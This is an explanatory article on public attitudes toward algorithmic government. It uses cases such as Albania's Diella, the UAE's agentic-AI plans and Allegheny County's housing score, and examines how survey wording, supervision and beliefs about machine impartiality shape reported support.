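# Folk beliefs about machine obedience and public support for algorithmic government

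## What algorithmic government is and what people believe about machines

Algorithmic government is the use of computer systems to make, or help make, decisions that belong to public officials or elected representatives. An algorithm here is a step-by-step procedure that a computer follows to turn data about a person or case into a score, ranking, prediction or decision. Tax authorities use algorithms to pick returns for audit, school districts use them to assign pupils to schools, and judges consult them when deciding whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail. Algorithmic government goes further than online services such as a business registration website, which change how people reach an office but not how the office makes decisions.

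Many people believe a computer is fairer than an official because it wants nothing for itself and does what people tell it to do. Governments are aware of this belief. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented parliament with a "minister" called Diella, an AI-generated avatar whose job was to help keep corruption out of public spending. The avatar's speech included the assurance that it had "no personal ambition or interests" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). Rama promised public tenders that would be "100% incorruptible", DW reported. It is hard to say how much of the public's support for algorithmic government rests on this belief, partly because the belief combines several different claims.

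### Automating, advising, replacing

Computers can enter government at three levels. At one level, they automate administration, taking over work that civil servants used to do under rules set by politicians. The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan of this kind. Its government intends to move half of its sectors, services and operations to "agentic AI" within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Agentic AI is software that carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one.

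At the level of advising politicians, the system offers analysis and recommendations, and ministers still decide. The Emirates are an example here too. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government* reports that the country's National Artificial Intelligence System would have an advisory seat in the cabinet from January 2026.

At the level of replacing politicians, the system itself holds the office or makes the final decision. There are almost no pure cases. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes an "AI mayor" that has stood for election in Tama City, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, and lost votes from one election to the next. Diella has the title of minister, but its first speech included a promise to help people rather than replace them. When Rama presented a new procurement system in 2026, he described Diella collecting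 bidders' records and supervising the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of offers. In its summary of the system, in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* ("The new model of centralised procurement"), the government promised that humans would still make the decisions, so Diella, as described, is closer to an assistant than a replacement for a minister.

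The levels matter because a person can be happy to let a computer pick tax returns for audit but refuse to let one set the tax rate. The levels can also be hard to tell apart. If officials nearly always follow a computer's ranking, the ranking in practice determines the outcome, even if the officials formally make the decision.

### The case for it

Advocates of algorithmic government promise consistency, speed and less bias. In *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?*, Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues (2024) asked people in 16 countries about eight possible reasons for supporting it. They classed some as efficiency reasons, such as faster and cheaper decisions, smaller government and less fraud, and the rest as fairness reasons, which concern keeping officials' biases and applicants' identities from influencing the outcome.

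A serious argument for algorithmic government is that human judgment often goes wrong. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists the kinds of error: bias, which pushes decisions in one direction; noise, which makes two officials, or one official on two different days, reach different answers on the same facts; and ordinary slips such as typos, poor recall and bad arithmetic. A fixed formula removes the noise, but whether it removes the bias depends on the formula and its data. Sidhu and colleagues point to cases in criminal justice and health care where algorithms produced racially unequal results.

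### Four properties that everyday talk merges

When people call a machine "neutral" or "fair", they may mean that it is disinterested, impartial, or obedient, or that it serves the public. A machine can have one of these qualities without the others, as the example of a housing list shows.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a computer program to rank homeless people for scarce housing. The program predicts what will happen to an applicant who stays unhoused for another 12 months. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) lists the four events it predicts: a mental health inpatient stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency room visits, and a further spell in a shelter or with street outreach teams. The county treats these as indicators of harm and combines the predictions into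 a ten-point score. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes how workers use a tool of the same design in an unnamed county. A worker asks a few questions to check eligibility and presses a button. The program then pulls the applicant's records from the county's data warehouse, and the score determines the applicant's place on the waiting lists.

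**Disinterest** means having no personal stake in a decision, such as money, office or friends to favour. The program has no relatives on the list and no landlord to please, which is a real gain where officials take bribes. But the county that commissioned the program does have interests, because it has a budget.

**Impartiality** means treating like cases alike, without favour to any person or group, so two applicants with identical records get identical scores. Disinterest does not guarantee impartiality. A programmer could add two points for residents of one neighbourhood, and the computer would apply the bonus even though it had nothing to gain.

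Impartiality also doesn't guarantee that groups fare equally. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, analyze a strict ranking, in which policymakers sort applicants into categories and serve the highest category first. Suppose there are *B* homes, the categories above yours use up *S* of them, and your own category has *n* people. Everyone in your category then has the same chance of a home, which is 1 if there are enough homes left for all of you, (*B* − *S*)/*n* if there are enough for only some, and 0 if there are none.

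In an invented example, 200 people apply for 100 homes, and a program puts 80 of them in the top category, 40 in the middle and 80 at the bottom. Everyone at the top gets a home, half of the middle does, and nobody at the bottom does. Half of the applicants have long records with public services (60 are in the top category, 20 in the middle and 20 at the bottom), and the other half have thin records (20, 20 and 60). The first group gets 70 homes and the second gets 30, although the program treated everyone within each category the same. With only 40 homes, the split becomes 30 to 10, so the first group goes from getting a little over twice as many homes as the second to getting three times as many. Moon and Guha show that under strict ranking this ratio can grow without limit as resources run short.

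They compare this with a weighted system, in which each category receives a fixed share of the homes. If the three categories on the invented list got 60, 20 and 20 of the 100 homes, the groups would end up with 60 and 40. People chose which scheme to use, and the computer would carry out either one equally faithfully.

**Obedience** means following instructions, whoever wrote them and whatever they leave out. The program ranks people by predicted hospital stays and jail bookings because the county set it up to, and it will not move a woman up the list for being visibly frightened, though staff can. In the county that Kuo and colleagues studied, workers who thought a score misjudged someone could use an older style of questionnaire instead, and in rare cases could ask for an exception to both the score and the questionnaire.

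**Serving the public** means making decisions that meet the needs of the people they are meant for. A computer can be disinterested, impartial and obedient and still fail to do this, because success also depends on the instructions and their consequences. Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people: four county workers, five staff of non-profit services, and 12 people who were or had been homeless. One formerly homeless man thought the tool favoured people who cause problems for others over people who suffer inwardly. A service provider observed that the predicted events are expensive for public institutions, and suspected that the score tracked cost more closely than harm. A county worker described someone who goes to the emergency room every week but stops because they have moved into a tent, which makes their record look better even though their health is probably worse.

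Twenty-one interviews cannot establish that a tool ranks people badly, but one of Allegheny County's own figures gives the complaint some support. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023, since updated) reports how well the score identified people who would later be homeless. The measure is the chance that the tool scores a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Before a 2025 update the figure was 0.54, which is surprisingly low for a tool used to prioritize housing. It rose to 0.68 after the county added homelessness itself to the events the tool predicts.

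The county can fairly reply that it set out to rank people by harm, not by further homelessness, and that the questionnaire the tool replaced asked people in distress intrusive questions. But this is an argument about what the list is for, and no property of the computer can settle it. The party to question is the principal, the person or body that sets a decision-maker's instructions and on whose behalf it acts. Albania's opposition seems to have understood this. Its members believed that the government would use Diella to hide graft, though they did not explain how, and the avatar's own lack of ambition does not address that suspicion.

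A specification failure is harm caused by a system pursuing the objective or rule people gave it, when that differs from what they wanted. For example, a county might want to house the sickest people first but rank them by recorded hospital visits, which would leave sick people who avoid hospitals without housing.

### Aversion and appreciation

Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human decision-maker over an algorithm. In Sunstein and Gaffe's strict sense, people prefer the human even though the algorithm performs better. Writers also use the term loosely, for people who prefer the human when nobody knows which performs better, or when the human performs better and the preference is reasonable. Henning and Langenbach (2024) note in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* that many researchers also treat any lower rating of the algorithm, on trust, fairness or suitability, as a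 sign of aversion. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite preference, for an algorithm's advice or decision over a human's, and it can also be reasonable or unreasonable.

In the strict definition, "performs better" means better at some specified goal. A county worker in Kuo and colleagues' study asked, "Whose version of better is that?" Someone who rejects the housing tool because it ranks by the wrong things is disputing the goal, but a survey would probably still count that person as averse to algorithms.

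Neither attitude is a fixed trait. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants in experiments on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion was weaker in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years, though public safety was among the areas where people reacted worse. A second pooled analysis, of more than 160 studies, summarised in MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, suggests that people favour AI only when they think it more capable than a human and also think the task needs no personal treatment. Otherwise they prefer the human. A recruiter may see ranking résumés as impersonal work while the applicants see it as personal, and a taxpayer and someone waiting for a home would probably differ in the same way. People also discount an algorithm's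 advice more heavily once they have seen it make a mistake.

### How researchers measure these attitudes

A **poll item** is a question put to every respondent in the same words. Sidhu and colleagues describe a European survey that made people choose between two statements. Respondents could prefer algorithms as judges because "They make more objective decisions that are the same for everyone," or they could say that algorithms might be objective but that they felt uneasy and preferred humans. Neither statement fit respondents who wanted the algorithm because it is quick. With a good sample, a poll item shows how many people will accept a particular wording and how that varies by age or country, but it shows little about why. The results also depend on how answers are coded. Sidhu and colleagues counted "not sure" as failing to accept a reason, which lowers measured support.

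In a **vignette experiment**, researchers randomly give respondents different versions of a short case description. Henning and Langenbach showed 4,250 people in Germany three cases: an asylum seeker who wants to move closer to his sister, a mother who needs a daycare place, and a graduate applying for a master's course. They randomly assigned participants to read about either human or automated decisions, with one of five styles of explanation, ranging from none to reasons tailored to the case. Because assignment was random, differences in the groups' average ratings that are larger than chance would produce come from the text. Participants rated the human decisions as fairer, and tailored reasons removed most of the difference.

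That is good evidence that the wording caused the difference, but weaker evidence of what respondents were thinking, since "automated" may bring to mind speed, low cost and having no one to complain to all at once. Respondents also have nothing at stake when they give a rating.

A **conjoint experiment** can partly separate those thoughts. Respondents choose between two options whose features vary at random, usually several times. For example, one housing list might be ranked by a computer, with few errors and no right of appeal, and the other by an official, with more errors and a right of appeal. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature matters, and so how much extra accuracy would make up for losing the right of appeal. Sidhu and colleagues recommend the method for finding out which reasons for algorithmic government matter most to people. However, it covers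 only the features researchers include, the choices are still hypothetical, and an average can hide two groups with opposite preferences.

Finally, researchers can watch an **actual choice with money at stake**. Participants choose between a person's forecast and an algorithm's, or revise their own guess after seeing one, and earn more if they end up closer to the truth. This is the best test of aversion in the strict sense, because the researchers know which source performs better and participants who prefer the worse one tend to earn less. The drawback is that the task is unlike government. Participants are using advice to guess a number for a few dollars, with no power over anyone else and no official to distrust. Elections are real choices about government, but they mix opinions about machines with other considerations. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports that the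 AI mayor of Tama received 516 votes in 2022. Those votes also reflect the campaign and the rival candidates.

### Three explanations of support

Researchers and commentators explain public support for algorithmic government in three main ways. The first is that people trust machines to decide fairly because machines have no interests of their own. The second is that people judge a machine as they would any tool, by its results and by whether an accountable human stays in control of it. The third is that support comes from a low opinion of politicians and officials, so citizens can favour a computer without thinking especially well of computers.

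## How much support there is and how the question changes the answer

Published estimates of public support for algorithmic government vary widely. In one European survey from 2024, 79% of people accepted AI for matching job seekers to jobs, while 8% accepted it for deciding parole without human supervision. Some of that gap reflects real differences in how people see the two tasks. In other cases, the wording of the question explains much of the variation, and the best-known polls are among the hardest to interpret.

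### Polls on replacing politicians

In January 2019, as part of its regular survey of European attitudes to technology, IE University in Spain asked 2,576 adults in eight countries how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019) reports that a quarter were somewhat or totally in favour. Support ranged from 19% in Portugal to 43% in the Netherlands, with the UK at 31% and Spain at 26%.

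The 25% figure is slightly odd, because the eight country figures average 29% and only Portugal's is below 25%. The most likely reason is that the 25% is a share of everyone surveyed, including people who skipped the question. On another question in the same survey, 14% gave no answer. If the same share skipped this one, 29% of those who answered would be 25% of everyone.

The university titled its press statement *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, but the question had not mentioned politicians. Someone could say yes to it while expecting ministers to keep most of their work.

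Two years later the figure had doubled. In January 2021 the university surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States, and asked how they would feel about having fewer national parliamentarians and "giving those seats to an artificial intelligence algorithm". IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) reports that 51% of Europeans were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of Britons and 60% of Americans were against. The press statement this time was titled *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, which makes it sound as if all MPs would be replaced, though the question proposed replacing only some of them.

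The first part of the proposal, reducing the number of parliamentarians, matters a lot. Someone who thinks there are too many politicians could say yes for that reason alone, without any opinion about algorithms. In September 2020, four months before the survey, about 70% of Italian voters chose to cut their parliament by a third, so it isn't surprising that 59% of Italians surveyed liked the plan. Oscar Jonsson, one of the survey's main researchers, also read the result as partly about politicians. He told CNBC, in a story carried by NBC Washington, that people were blaming them. That is his interpretation, since the survey did not ask people for their reasons.

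The rest of the wording favoured the algorithm. Respondents had to imagine one "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". Someone would have to set the instructions of a real algorithm in parliament, and it could not maximise the interests of both a landlord and a tenant. By telling respondents the machine would work for them, the pollsters removed the main reason to distrust an obedient machine, which is that it may be obeying someone else.

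The answer options on the parliament question probably raised support too. Respondents could be strongly or somewhat for or against, but they couldn't choose "don't know", so undecided people had to pick a side. Only 16% of Europeans were strongly in favour. On other questions in the same survey, 17% of Europeans chose "don't know" about facial recognition and 41% did about whether to side with the US or China.

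In the same survey, only 30% of Europeans said they would rather have AI than a human decide on their welfare payments, even though they were first told that AI is often more accurate than humans. AI had less support for welfare decisions than for seats in parliament in all nine European countries. In France, 24% chose it for welfare payments and 52% supported it for parliament. If people wanted algorithms in parliament because they thought machines generally decide better than humans, support for using them in the welfare office should have been about as high. The welfare question also differs in that it concerns the respondent's own money and forces a choice between human and machine, but the gap suggests that the 51% support for AI in parliament has a good deal to do with how people see parliament itself.

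It is tempting to read the two IE polls as a surge in support between 2019 and 2021. Six countries took part in both:

| Country | January 2019: AI makes important decisions | January 2021: fewer parliamentarians, AI gets the seats |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 26% | 66% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% |
| France | 25% | 52% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% |
| UK | 31% | 31% |

With roughly 250 to 320 respondents per country, each figure could be off by about six points through chance, which is far too little to explain the rise in Spain. But IE University changed both the question and the panel of respondents between the two surveys, and a pandemic began in the same period, so nobody can say how much of the rise each of these caused. The later editions don't help much, because the university writes new questions for nearly every wave, and its 2025 edition has none about replacing politicians.

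### Helping members of parliament or deciding for them

A cleaner approach is to ask about help and replacement separately, as Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara did in *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025). In November 2024, they asked online panels in the UK and Japan how much they supported AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions, and how much they supported "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". Respondents answered on a scale from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). After excluding people who left questions unanswered or said "don't know", the sample had 990 respondents in the UK and 2,117 in Japan.

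British respondents' average support was 2.12 for AI that helps legislators and 1.40 for AI that decides. Nearly four in five gave AI that decides the lowest possible score, and almost half gave that score to AI that helps. Japanese respondents were less opposed, averaging 2.48 for AI that helps and 2.21 for AI that decides. All four averages are below the midpoint of 3, so even AI that only helps was unpopular. König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, found that people in Germany were also sceptical about AI in politics.

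These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that half of Europe is ready for algorithms in parliament, though Britain was the least keen European country in 2021 too. The word "robots" may have put some people off. Dropping incomplete answers also removed a quarter of the British sample and about a fifth of the Japanese one, and those people may have held different views.

In both countries, people who trusted government more were more supportive of AI that helps legislators. In the UK, support was 0.10 higher for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale, so the most trusting people scored about 0.6 higher than the least trusting, other things equal. That effect halved once the researchers also accounted for people's general attitudes to AI. For AI that decides in place of politicians, trust in government made no detectable difference to support in the UK and a small positive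 difference in Japan.

This is some evidence against IE University's reading of its own polls, which is that people back AI because they have given up on politicians. If that were right, the people with the least trust in government should have been the most supportive, and they weren't. The models also adjust for trust in other people, so a generally trusting temperament probably doesn't explain the result. But trusting the government is not quite the same as thinking well of politicians, and a correlation in two countries can't settle the question.

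General attitudes to AI mattered more than trust. In the UK, a one-point rise in agreement that AI has many beneficial applications was associated with 0.23 more support for AI assistance, over twice the largest figure for trust. People who said AI scared them were less supportive of both uses. Right-wing British respondents were somewhat more favourable. Pickering and colleagues suggest in their discussion that this pattern is reversed in Japan, but their estimates for Japan show no significant link with ideology.

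### What the machine does and who supervises it

Most government algorithms are used for things like benefits, traffic and tax rather than the work of parliament. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (reported in Davies, 2024) asked 3,006 adults in ten countries whether they were comfortable with AI making six kinds of decision. Respondents could accept AI with some human supervision, accept fully automated AI, or reject AI.

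| Decision | Yes, with supervision | Yes, fully automatic | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting job seekers to opportunities | 54.4% | 24.5% | 21.1% |
| Optimizing city traffic | 54.6% | 22.8% | 22.6% |
| Processing tax returns | 48.7% | 16.2% | 35.1% |
| Setting welfare eligibility and amounts | 46.2% | 12.4% | 41.4% |
| Assessing immigration visas | 39.6% | 9.8% | 50.6% |
| Deciding eligibility for parole | 28.1% | 7.9% | 64.0% |

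For every task, most people who accepted AI wanted a human to supervise it. Support also drops as the AI gets more power over a particular person. It is lower for parole decisions, where a mistake can keep someone in prison, than for job suggestions, where a mistake wastes a few minutes of an applicant's time.

Welfare is a good example of how much the answer options matter. In 2021, 30% of Europeans preferred AI to a human for deciding their welfare payments. In 2024, 59% were comfortable with AI deciding welfare, but only 12% were comfortable with it doing so unsupervised. A newspaper could report any of these figures as "support for AI in the welfare system". The 2021 question had no option for people who wanted both a machine and a person, which was the most popular answer in 2024.

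How a task is described can matter as much as how it is supervised. *Automation scenarios* (2024) reports a survey of 4,501 people in Estonia, Germany and Sweden, conducted in October and November 2021. Respondents read short stories about government algorithms and rated them on a scale from 1 to 4. In one story, an employment service scores unemployed people with a 20-item questionnaire and sorts them into groups that get different training and support. Its average ratings were 2.47 in Germany, 2.35 in Sweden and 2.27 in Estonia, all just below the midpoint of 2.5. Job matching, which 79% of Europeans accepted in 2024, belongs to the same branch of government. But "connecting job seekers to opportunities" sounds like a favour, while a score can put people in the group that gets less help.

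People in all three countries were more positive about a second story, in which an algorithm estimates the risk that a child will come to harm at home. The averages were 2.90 in Sweden, 2.85 in Estonia and 2.79 in Germany. This suggests that high stakes don't always put people off. One possible reason is that a high score triggered a home visit and an interview with social workers, so a person would look at the family before anything drastic happened. Protecting children is also much harder to object to than ranking the unemployed.

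Americans draw similar lines between tasks. Between 15 April and 4 May 2021, *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (Lin, Schwanke, Farzan and colleagues, 2023) polled 1,566 residents of the county with the housing score. Of these, 71% approved of government algorithms in transport and 55% in public health, but only 37% approved of them in social services or in criminal justice. Non-White residents objected more strongly. Between 17% and 21% of them, depending on the group, strongly disagreed with using algorithms in criminal justice, compared with 7% of White residents. The exact percentages deserve some caution, even though the researchers weighted the answers to match the county's population, because the respondents were volunteers from a research registry and fewer than one in five of those invited took part.

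*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that people tend to be more supportive of AI where they see it as adding to human ability, and more sceptical where they see it as replacing judgement or threatening rights.

Pollsters can also raise support by supplying a reason. Sidhu and colleagues found that 55.6% of people accepted more than half of their eight reasons for algorithmic government. But every item offered a benefit, such as less waste, without a drawback, which made it easy to agree. The figure is best read as the share of people open to the case for algorithmic government, which is larger than the share who would choose it.

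### Choosing between a person and a machine

Support looks much lower when people have to choose between humans and algorithms. Sidhu and colleagues report that 64% preferred humans and 16% preferred algorithms in the 2019 European poll that set "more objective decisions" by algorithms against unease about computers. The statement about unease let respondents admit that algorithms might be objective and still reject them, and most chose it.

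Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, ran a larger test of this kind with nationally representative samples in six countries. Participants chose either a human or an algorithm to make each of ten decisions, most involving a serious risk. A strong majority preferred the human in every country.

The researchers also varied what people knew. A brief note on the human's expertise raised the human's majority by 3 percentage points, while one on the data behind the algorithm cut it by 11. With both notes, the majority shrank by 8 points, which equals the two separate effects combined. Kaiser and colleagues call the effects relatively modest, and the human kept the majority throughout. Still, 11 points is a large change from a sentence or two of information. It suggests that some people reject algorithms because they don't know what data the algorithm would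 use.

Experience seemed to matter more than information. The preference for humans reversed among participants who had good experiences with algorithms and also read about the algorithm's data. The link with experience is a correlation, and people who like algorithms may use them more and remember them more fondly.

In an earlier study, *Do People Like Algorithms?*, Sunstein and Reisch (2023) found that their test groups were about equally divided between human and algorithm when they had no information about either. Sunstein and Reisch called those findings highly preliminary, and the later national samples are a better guide to public opinion. The change in scenarios may also explain part of the difference between the earlier and later results.

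Neither study isolates attitudes toward government, and people can prefer a human doctor but still want a computer to check their taxes. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* reports that 90.3% of 3,010 Europeans surveyed in October 2025 said they would prefer a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes to a flawless AI boss. This suggests that performance alone may matter little. If respondents believed the AI boss would be flawless, their preference is algorithm aversion in the strict sense. But many may not have believed it, or may have thought that being a good boss involves more than avoiding mistakes.

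### Opinions about systems people have not noticed

Most people answering these polls have never knowingly dealt with a government algorithm. In Allegheny County, only 8% of residents said they knew of one that their city or county used, and another 25% weren't sure. Yet when Lin and colleagues showed them a list of actual tools, two thirds recognised at least one. Just over half had heard of the smart traffic lights, and 29% had heard of the predictive policing tool. Some probably claimed to recognise names they had never heard. Others may have known about the traffic lights without thinking of them as an algorithm, so even a simple measure of awareness depends on how the question is asked.

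Europeans say they know somewhat more. In the 2024 IE survey, 61% were unaware that their government used AI to deliver public services, and in Germany 79% were. People were fairly willing to accept AI in public services, but 86.5% wanted governments to get citizens' approval before using it for the six tasks in the survey, which few governments have done.

This lack of familiarity helps explain why small changes in wording shift poll results so much. People who have never seen a welfare algorithm have to rely mostly on the pollster's one-sentence description.

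Pollsters have recently begun asking about chatbots, which more people have used. YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026) asked Americans on 5 October 2026 about a chatbot that the federal government would run to answer their questions about its services. This chatbot would be closer to a helpline than to algorithmic government because it would not decide anything. People who trust chatbots but not the federal government, or vice versa, also have to combine the two opinions into one answer.

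### Wording, country and year

The main results look like this, grouped by the kind of question:

| Question | Source | Fieldwork | Place | Support for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes important national decisions | IE University | January 2019 | 8 European countries | 25% |
| Fewer parliamentarians, AI gets the seats | IE University | January 2021 | 9 European countries | 51% |
| AI decides for politicians | Pickering and colleagues | November 2024 | UK, Japan | 1.40 and 2.21 out of 5 |
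| AI helps parliamentarians | Pickering and colleagues | November 2024 | UK, Japan | 2.12 and 2.48 out of 5 |
| AI rather than a human sets my welfare payments | IE University | January 2021 | 9 European countries | 30% |
| AI sets welfare, supervised or not | IE University | Released October 2024 | 10 European countries | 59% |
| AI sets welfare, fully automatic | IE University | Released October 2024 | 10 European countries | 12% |
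| Algorithm sorts the unemployed | *Automation scenarios* | October–November 2021 | Estonia, Germany, Sweden | 2.27 to 2.47 out of 4 |
| Government should use algorithms in transport; in criminal justice | Lin and colleagues | April–May 2021 | Allegheny County | 71%; 37% |
| Accept most of eight reasons for government use | Sidhu and colleagues | Published May 2024 | 16 countries | 56% |
| Human or algorithm, ten risky decisions | Kaiser and colleagues | First posted February 2025 | 6 countries | A minority |
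| Fallible human boss or flawless AI boss | IE University | October 2025 | 10 European countries | 10% |

The effects of wording and task are the easiest to establish, because several surveys put different questions to the same people at the same time. Europeans surveyed in January 2021 were more supportive of an algorithm in parliament than in the welfare office, and in 2024 acceptance of welfare AI was 59% with a supervisor but 12% without one. Differences in country or year can't explain either gap. Wording and task are harder to separate from each other, because changing the task in a question also changes its wording.

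Some differences between countries look real. Britons were the Europeans least keen on AI in parliament in 2021, and in 2024 they were the most opposed of ten nationalities to AI decisions on welfare, tax, visas and parole. Spain's results are less consistent, with the highest European support for AI in parliament in 2021 but only 10.5% of Spaniards willing to trust an AI app to vote for them in 2024, the lowest share after the UK's. *Automation scenarios* found only small differences between Estonia, Germany and Sweden, and Sidhu and colleagues traced most of the variation between their 16 countries to individual characteristics such as age, education and income.

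Between the 2021 and 2024 surveys, chatbots went from a curiosity to something people use at work. Attitudes may well have shifted too, but how much is unknown because none of these pollsters asked the same question about government before and after.

Who says yes also depends on the type of question. Older and more educated people were more likely to accept Sidhu and colleagues' reasons for using algorithms in government, but support for replacing politicians showed the opposite pattern. Younger Europeans were the most open to AI in parliament in 2021. In both the UK and Japan, older people and graduates gave less support to AI that decides for politicians, once Pickering and colleagues had accounted for attitudes to AI. An explanation of why younger people support AI in parliament may therefore not explain why older people accept algorithms for tasks such as checking tax returns.

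## The view that people trust machines because machines want nothing for themselves

Most people know little about how a tax or welfare algorithm works, but nearly everyone has an opinion about self-serving officials. Perhaps that opinion drives support for algorithmic government, since a computer has nothing to gain from a bribe.

The idea draws on two bodies of research that developed separately. Political scientists studied what Americans want from their government, and communication researchers studied how people react to computers.

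### Keeping decisions away from self-interested people

In the late 1990s the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse studied what kind of government would satisfy Americans. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), they argued that most people dislike politics and would happily leave it to somebody else who can't profit from it. This was nearly the opposite of the usual view, that people wanted more say. The title refers to the stealth bomber, which doesn't normally show up on radar. Similarly, people want democratic procedures to be there in an emergency, but they don't want to watch them every day.

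If this is right, demands for more public participation are easy to misread. Citizens ask for influence because it is the most obvious check on self-serving politicians, and many would not take part if something else stopped politicians from enriching themselves.

The evidence comes from focus groups and a national survey in 1998. In *The Perils of Voice and The Desire for Stealth Democracy*, Theiss-Morse (2002) reports that 86% of respondents thought elected officials would help the country more if they stopped talking and acted. Nearly a third agreed that government would run better if it left decisions to successful business people, and a similar share said the same of unelected, independent experts. Nearly half agreed with at least one of these proposals, although both would take power from voters as well as politicians.

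In an experiment Theiss-Morse ran with Hibbing, some participants could tell a self-interested decision-maker what they wanted, and others could not. Those who had spoken up were much more upset with the outcome and the process. Theiss-Morse thinks this was because the decision-maker had heard their case and still chosen to benefit herself. Earlier research had found that people in court, by contrast, were more accepting of the judge's decision when they felt they had been heard, even if they lost. Theiss-Morse attributes the difference to people seeing judges as neutral.

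None of this research asked about computers, but a computer seems to fit the role. In 2002, Hibbing and Theiss-Morse even warned that Americans might seize the first chance of "government by autopilot", which they meant as a metaphor. They thought the main thing holding Americans back was the belief that politicians are self-serving.

The inference from support for stealth democracy to support for machines is still weak. Successful business people don't have a reputation for selflessness, so some of the respondents who chose them probably wanted competence or speed. König also found that Germans with a technocratic notion of democracy, in which experts should run things, were not more accepting of AI in politics. Acceptance was higher only among people who thought any arrangement was fine if it gave people what they wanted. This doesn't refute the explanation, since someone can want experts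 for their knowledge rather than their honesty, but it suggests that people who favor unelected decision-makers don't necessarily favor computers in that role.

The popular view of government that Hibbing and Theiss-Morse describe also contains a mistake, because people tend to assume that the common good will be obvious once selfishness is out of the way. In the 1998 survey, 80% believed that Americans broadly agreed on the country's most important problem, but the most common answer, crime, came from 6.5% of respondents. Because people disagree about priorities, someone would still have to tell a disinterested computer which problem to work on.

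### The machine heuristic

In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim define the "machine heuristic" as the mental shortcut that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. They had 160 people make airline reservations with either a machine agent or a human one. People were more willing to give their credit card details to the machine. According to Penn State, this was true only of people who already believed in the heuristic, and the type of agent made no difference to the others.

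Sundar suggested that people may trust machines because they believe machines don't gossip or intend to use their data unlawfully, which is close to believing that machines are disinterested. He also pointed out that the people who build and run the machine might intend to use the data unlawfully, and could exploit this trust.

A shortcut of this kind would help explain how people answer survey questions about government systems they have never noticed. But it covers several beliefs, and the belief that machines want nothing for themselves is only one of them. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2022) separate a positive version, that machines are more accurate and precise than people, from a negative version, that machines can't make nuanced subjective judgements. They found that individual differences relating to trust help predict which version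 a person applies.

In a more recent experiment with 291 American adults, *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI fact-checkers. People's trust depended on how strongly the interface triggered the positive version of this shortcut. That is good evidence that the shortcut exists, but weaker evidence that motives matter, because people can trust a machine simply for its accuracy, as they do a thermometer.

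### More impartial, but not preferred

*Artificial intelligence can't be charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) tested the role of impartiality more directly. Its three studies used participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and concerned decisions about the participants themselves.

In Study 1, about 120 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies. An experienced human resources manager would make the hiring decision at one company using personal judgement, and an AI program would make it at the other using large amounts of data. Participants rated which procedure would be more impartial on a scale from −10 (the human) to +10 (the AI). The average rating was 4.18, clearly favouring the AI, but 76.7% of participants chose the human manager.

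Participants also thought the human gave them a better chance of getting the job, which may explain much of the gap. One wrote, "The machine doesn't take into account my charm". Among the minority who picked the AI, 93% gave reasons to do with bias and impartiality. Belief in machine impartiality is therefore common and seems to matter a great deal to people who choose the machine, but most people who hold the belief don't act on it.

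People can rate a machine as more impartial without rating it as fairer overall. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) found that people judged identical assessments less fair when they came from an algorithm. Fairness presumably includes things such as being listened to, which even an impartial machine may seem unable to offer.

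In Study 2, 369 participants considered decisions about hiring, layoffs, university admission and a loan. For each decision, they chose between a computer program that ignored demographic characteristics and a human who preferred applicants of a certain race, gender, age or social class. The researchers told participants, at random, that they had the characteristics the human preferred, that they lacked them, or that they didn't know whether they had them.

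| What participants knew about the human's bias | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| It favoured them | 63% | 37% |
| They didn't know which way it would go | 37% | 63% |
| It went against them | 19% | 81% |

Because the groups were random, the figures give a rough breakdown of motives. At most 37% would choose the impartial computer even over a human who favoured them, and at most 19% would choose the human even when the human was biased against them. For the remaining 44% or more, the choice depended on who stood to benefit. People seem to value impartiality most when they expect bias to hurt them, and quite a few will give it up when bias helps them.

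The 63% who chose the AI when they didn't know the direction of the bias are the most relevant group for government. Few people applying for a permit or a school place know whether the official will like them. If they suspect favouritism but can't tell who benefits, this result suggests most would choose the AI.

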